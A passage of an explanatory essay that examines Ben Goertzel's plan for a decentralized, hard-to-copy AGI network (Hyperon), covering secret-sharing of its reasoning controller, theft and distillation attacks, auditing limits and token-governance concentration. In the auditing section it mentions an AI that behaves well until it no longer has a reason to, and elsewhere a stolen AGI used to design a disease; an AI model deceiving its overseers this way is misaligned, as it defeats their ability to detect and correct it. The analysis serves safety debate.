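He is also partly creating the first condition himself. He says that once AGI can run anywhere, it can no longer be locked up, so the only choice is between kinds of decentralization. But today's leading models need huge data centres, and he expects Hyperon to end that dependence. If it succeeds, governments will lose a means of control they now have. That loss can be a reason to build Hyperon only if somebody else would soon cause it anyway.

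Goertzel gave Shapira a more definite view of takeoff than he gave in his essay. He expected AGI by about 2029 and a massive increase in its abilities six to 12 months later. He hoped that, out of caution, it would improve itself more slowly than it could. OmegaClaw now shows a simple form of this caution by testing changes on a clone of itself first. But careful testing takes time, and the network also has to stay ahead of every copy, including copies whose owners skip the tests.

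### Whether a copy would fall behind

Blockchains give some support to the idea that a copy loses its value when it leaves the network. In 2017 a group forked Bitcoin to create Bitcoin Cash, copying the code and the record of who owned what, but the new currency stayed far smaller than the original. But money is useful only where other people accept it, whereas a stolen AI can go on answering questions and writing programs even if nobody else uses it.

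Staying ahead of a copy may not be enough either. Suppose an AI becomes able to cause a catastrophe at level 100 on some scale of ability. Someone copies the network when it is at level 50, and the copy doubles in ability every year while the network doubles every six months. After a year the network is at 200, but the copy has reached 100 and can cause a catastrophe. The network's growing lead protects people only if the network can find and stop the copy in time.

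Goertzel sees this problem. In his example, a group gets hold of an AGI only a tenth as intelligent as the global network, uses it to design a deadly disease, and waits in a bunker while most of humanity dies. He also accepts that a wealthy opponent such as a state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages elsewhere. In Part 2 of the essay, he tries to make copying much harder.

### Splitting up the controller

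The plan begins with Hyperon's inference controller, which chooses each next step in the system's logical reasoning. The number of possible steps is enormous, and most are useless. Nobody can write good rules for this choice by hand, so the controller has to learn from past successes and failures. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, Goertzel expects a controller that has learned from biology, finance and many other fields to be far better than one that has learned from a single field.

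A thief would want to copy that controller, so Goertzel proposes that no single computer should ever hold all of it. He calls this "cryptographic laterality", and it combines two existing techniques. Secret sharing divides information into shares that reveal nothing separately, and multiparty computation lets the holders calculate with their shares without putting them together.

Suppose the controller gives a possible next step 42 points for one reason and 15 for another. Three computers can add the points without any of them learning either number. They keep only the last two digits of each sum:

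| | Computer A | Computer B | Computer C | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of the first number | 17 | 88 | 37 | 42 |
| Shares of the second number | 60 | 71 | 84 | 15 |
| Each computer adds its own two shares | 77 | 59 | 21 | 57 |

The shares in the first row add up to 142, which gives 42. Someone who steals A's and B's shares learns nothing about that number, because C's share could be anything from 00 to 99. The three computers publish only their answers in the last row, and anyone can work out the total of 57 from them. Other calculations, such as finding which of two hidden totals is larger, take more messages between the computers and are slower.

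Goertzel's network would do the same with a far more complicated controller, and would reveal only the next action. A real system would let a set number of computers act for the whole, so it could continue when some were offline. The group needed would depend on the task. A routine question might need no special group, while one that combined biology and chemistry might need trusted computers from each field, independent checkers and people responsible for governance. The network would do most of its reasoning in the ordinary way and use the slow, protected method only for the controller's most valuable choices.

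Goertzel requires that the AI's reasoning fail when enough of the right pieces are missing. Running it on many computers does not guarantee this, because if one of them did all the important work, a thief could take that one and ignore the rest. Goertzel thinks this requirement need not make the AI much less capable, because there are many good ways to reason and designers can pick one that is hard to steal.

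His safety requirement for the network is *F* < *θ* < *W*. *F* is the most dangerous ability that an attacker could extract with a given budget and amount of time, *θ* is the level of ability at which a separate system could cause a catastrophe, and *W* is the ability of the whole network.

If the danger level *θ* is 100 and the network's ability is 500, an attacker who extracts 12% of that ability gets 60, which is below the danger level. When the network reaches 1,000, the same 12% is 120, which is above it. Goertzel's team would then have to keep attackers below 10%, and below 2% when the network reached 5,000. The protection has to improve as fast as the network does, and somebody has to know where the danger level is. An attacker might also combine the stolen part with an open-weight model, and so need less from the network each year as those models improve.

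### The weaknesses Goertzel admits

Goertzel considers distillation the main remaining attack. An attacker would observe the network's behavior for a long time and train another AI to imitate it, without seeing the controller. He would limit how many questions people could ask, look for suspicious patterns, and keep changing the controller so that imitations went out of date. Companies protect their closed models with similar measures, so users of the open network would have to accept some of the same supervision.

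An attacker could also create enough false participants to form an authorized group. Multiparty computation doesn't protect against this, or against real participants who are authorized to use the controller and ask it for something harmful, because in both cases the system is working as designed. Preventing either requires a trustworthy way to identify people and judge their reputations. One badly written log could also record the controller in readable form and "quietly destroy the entire story".

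The network would be most vulnerable at the start, before it had the large body of protected experience that is supposed to make the whole much better than any part. Someone could copy it then and develop the copy privately. Later improvements to the protection would not affect that copy, much as a developer cannot recall open weights after they are released.

### Can people inspect what nobody may see?

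In Part 1 Goertzel argued that Hyperon would be safer than a company's AI because people could see how it reasons. In Part 2 he hid the controller, the part that chooses what Hyperon reasons about next. Auditors could still watch the actions the controller chose, record who had authorized them, and test the controller on difficult cases. Cryptographic proofs could also show that it had followed a particular rule without revealing the rest of its workings.

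These checks work for faults that somebody has thought to look for. They are less useful against the silent failure that Yudkowsky described in 2003, in which an AI behaves well until it no longer has a reason to. To look for an unexpected motive, researchers would want to examine the whole controller and experiment on it. But they would have to assemble it on one machine, creating the complete controller that the design is meant to keep from thieves. A few trusted inspectors might do this in a secure building, but safety would then depend on a small group again.

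The amount of computation the method requires may force another compromise. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining blockchains and AI, compares ways for blockchains to use private data from outside. It finds that only special secure chips are practical for large calculations at present. Multiparty computation suits fairly simple statements, such as whether a person is old enough for a service. Goertzel hopes to avoid the problem by protecting only a thin layer, but nobody has shown that a layer thin enough for the method to be practical would hold enough of the intelligence to make the rest harmless. If the network used secure chips instead, everyone would have to trust the few companies that make them.

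### Open code without the right to leave

Hyperon's code can be open even if the network cannot be copied, because Goertzel would publish the programs but withhold what they had learned. This is nearly the reverse of an open-weight release. Researchers could study Hyperon's methods and build their own systems, but they could not inspect the trained system itself, as EleutherAI's users do.

Users would also lose much of the protection that a fork provides. If a bad group gained control of Goertzel's network, its users could copy the programs but not the intelligence. A network that stops criminals from taking the AI also stops honest users from taking it, so who governs the network matters far more.

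Goertzel's aim of avoiding a chokepoint is also in some tension with making the network hard to copy. He wants Hyperon to run on ordinary machines so that nobody needs a giant data centre, but the less equipment it needs, the more easily a government or company could take the open code and train a rival from scratch, without stealing anything. To be hard to copy, his network would have to gain so much from its users' experience that even a rich rival could not catch up by buying more computers.

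### What Hyperon can do so far

All this assumes that Hyperon will become powerful enough for people to want to steal it. Goertzel told Shapira that his team had spent three years on the infrastructure, which "now basically works", and was rebuilding its earlier prototypes on top of it. He would speed up all AI research if he could, because he expected to reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government.

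Goertzel's best evidence was OmegaClaw, which keeps a lasting record of its conversations, its actions and the changes it has made to itself. He said that this made it feel less like a tool and more like "some weird AI dude", and that it was much more capable than he had expected. He admitted that the improvement did not necessarily show up on standard tests, but said that ChatGPT had not led those tests at first either, and people could still see that it was impressive.

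Such impressions are a poor basis for comparing Hyperon with systems that now have strong results. The AGI Society, which Goertzel also leads, examined claims about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). On ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether an AI can work out the aims and rules of unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in one adapted to the model. Goertzel gave no comparable score for Hyperon in either of his 2026 essays.

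Goertzel's team also has not shown that a Hyperon network becomes much more capable as it grows, and the argument depends on this even more than on a high score. Researchers could test it on a small scale by training one controller on many fields and others on single fields, then measuring how much ability a thief would keep after taking a tenth or half of the network. Goertzel has begun the mathematics but has reported no such experiment.

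The number of participants is also uncertain. Hayes reports that Fetch.ai advertised between 2.7 and 3 million agents, while an outside audit in early 2026 found just over 36,000 active on its network. The larger figure apparently included agents that people had only registered. These are Fetch.ai's agents and not Hyperon's, but the gap is a reason for caution about the size of the Alliance's community.

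### Who controls token networks

An interview carried by DL News describes two main safeguards for ASI:Chain, which are checking what a program will do before it runs and democratic governance. The democratic part includes delegated proof-of-stake, in which token holders lend their voting power to the operators who run the chain. People with more tokens get more votes, like shareholders in a company, rather than one vote each.

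The best measurements of such control come from Bittensor, the network on which Templar trained Covenant-72B. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed almost two years of records from its 64 subnets, which are separate markets for different AI services. Participants lock up tokens as a "stake", which gives them influence. In the median subnet, the top 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could together form a majority, which would mean at most four wallets in a subnet with 500.

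Part of this inequality arises because the count includes many wallets belonging to miners, who supply the AI services and may have little stake. Among validators, who judge the miners' work, the top 1% still held about two thirds of the stake in the median subnet. One person can also own several wallets, which would make control more concentrated than it looks, while one large wallet may hold tokens on behalf of many people.

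Rewards also depended heavily on wealth. Lui and Sun found a correlation of about 0.8 to 0.95 between validators' stakes and their earnings, where 1 is a perfect match. For miners, the correlation between earnings and a score based on validators' opinions of their work was only about 0.1 to 0.3. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated, which gives some hope that control spreads with time. Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. Their data end on 12 February 2025, the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, so current figures may differ.

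Goertzel accepts that large holders can capture this sort of voting, and calls the problem unsolved. He wants votes to be weighted by reputation as well as tokens. *A Review on Building Blocks of Decentralized Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that SingularityNET was researching ways to reward people's contributions, and "liquid democracy", in which members vote directly or lend their vote to someone they trust. But any system that gives each person a vote needs a way to tell real people from false accounts. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) warns that a group could take over by buying tokens or running many false accounts, and that an AI governed through a blockchain would be hard to shut down afterwards.

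A thief might not need to buy tokens. *SoK* (2024), a review of decentralized AI, reports that on 2 July 2024 someone uploaded a false update of Bittensor's software that stole the keys to users' wallets. A similar attack would be especially serious for Goertzel's design. If the computers holding pieces of the controller all installed the same bad update, the attacker could control enough of them at once, wherever they were and whoever owned them.

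The Alliance's quarrel with Ocean shows how hard it can be to find out who is in charge. In 2023 Ocean put 719 million tokens, 51% of the supply, into a wallet "for community incentives". On 1 July 2025 the several people who held the wallet's keys converted 661 million Ocean tokens into FET, the Alliance's token. Unchained's *Ocean Protocol Accused of Dumping $120 Million in Fetch.ai Tokens* reports that the company Bubblemaps traced about 270 million FET from this wallet to an exchange or a private dealer by mid-October.

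Ocean said the tokens belonged to a separate community organization, which had moved them to a Cayman Islands company with Pon as its only director. In *To the ASI & Ocean Communities*, the ASI Alliance's remaining members asked which community vote had approved the conversion and who had chosen the keyholders. Anyone could follow the tokens on the blockchain, but it did not show who had authorized the transfers. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, offered a $250,000 bounty for information.

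The Alliance also chose its own response without a vote. According to ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, the directors decided to suspend the service that let people exchange Ocean's tokens for FET. Another 110 million FET remained for holders who had not yet converted. The directors asked lawyers whether they could let the community decide what to do with them.
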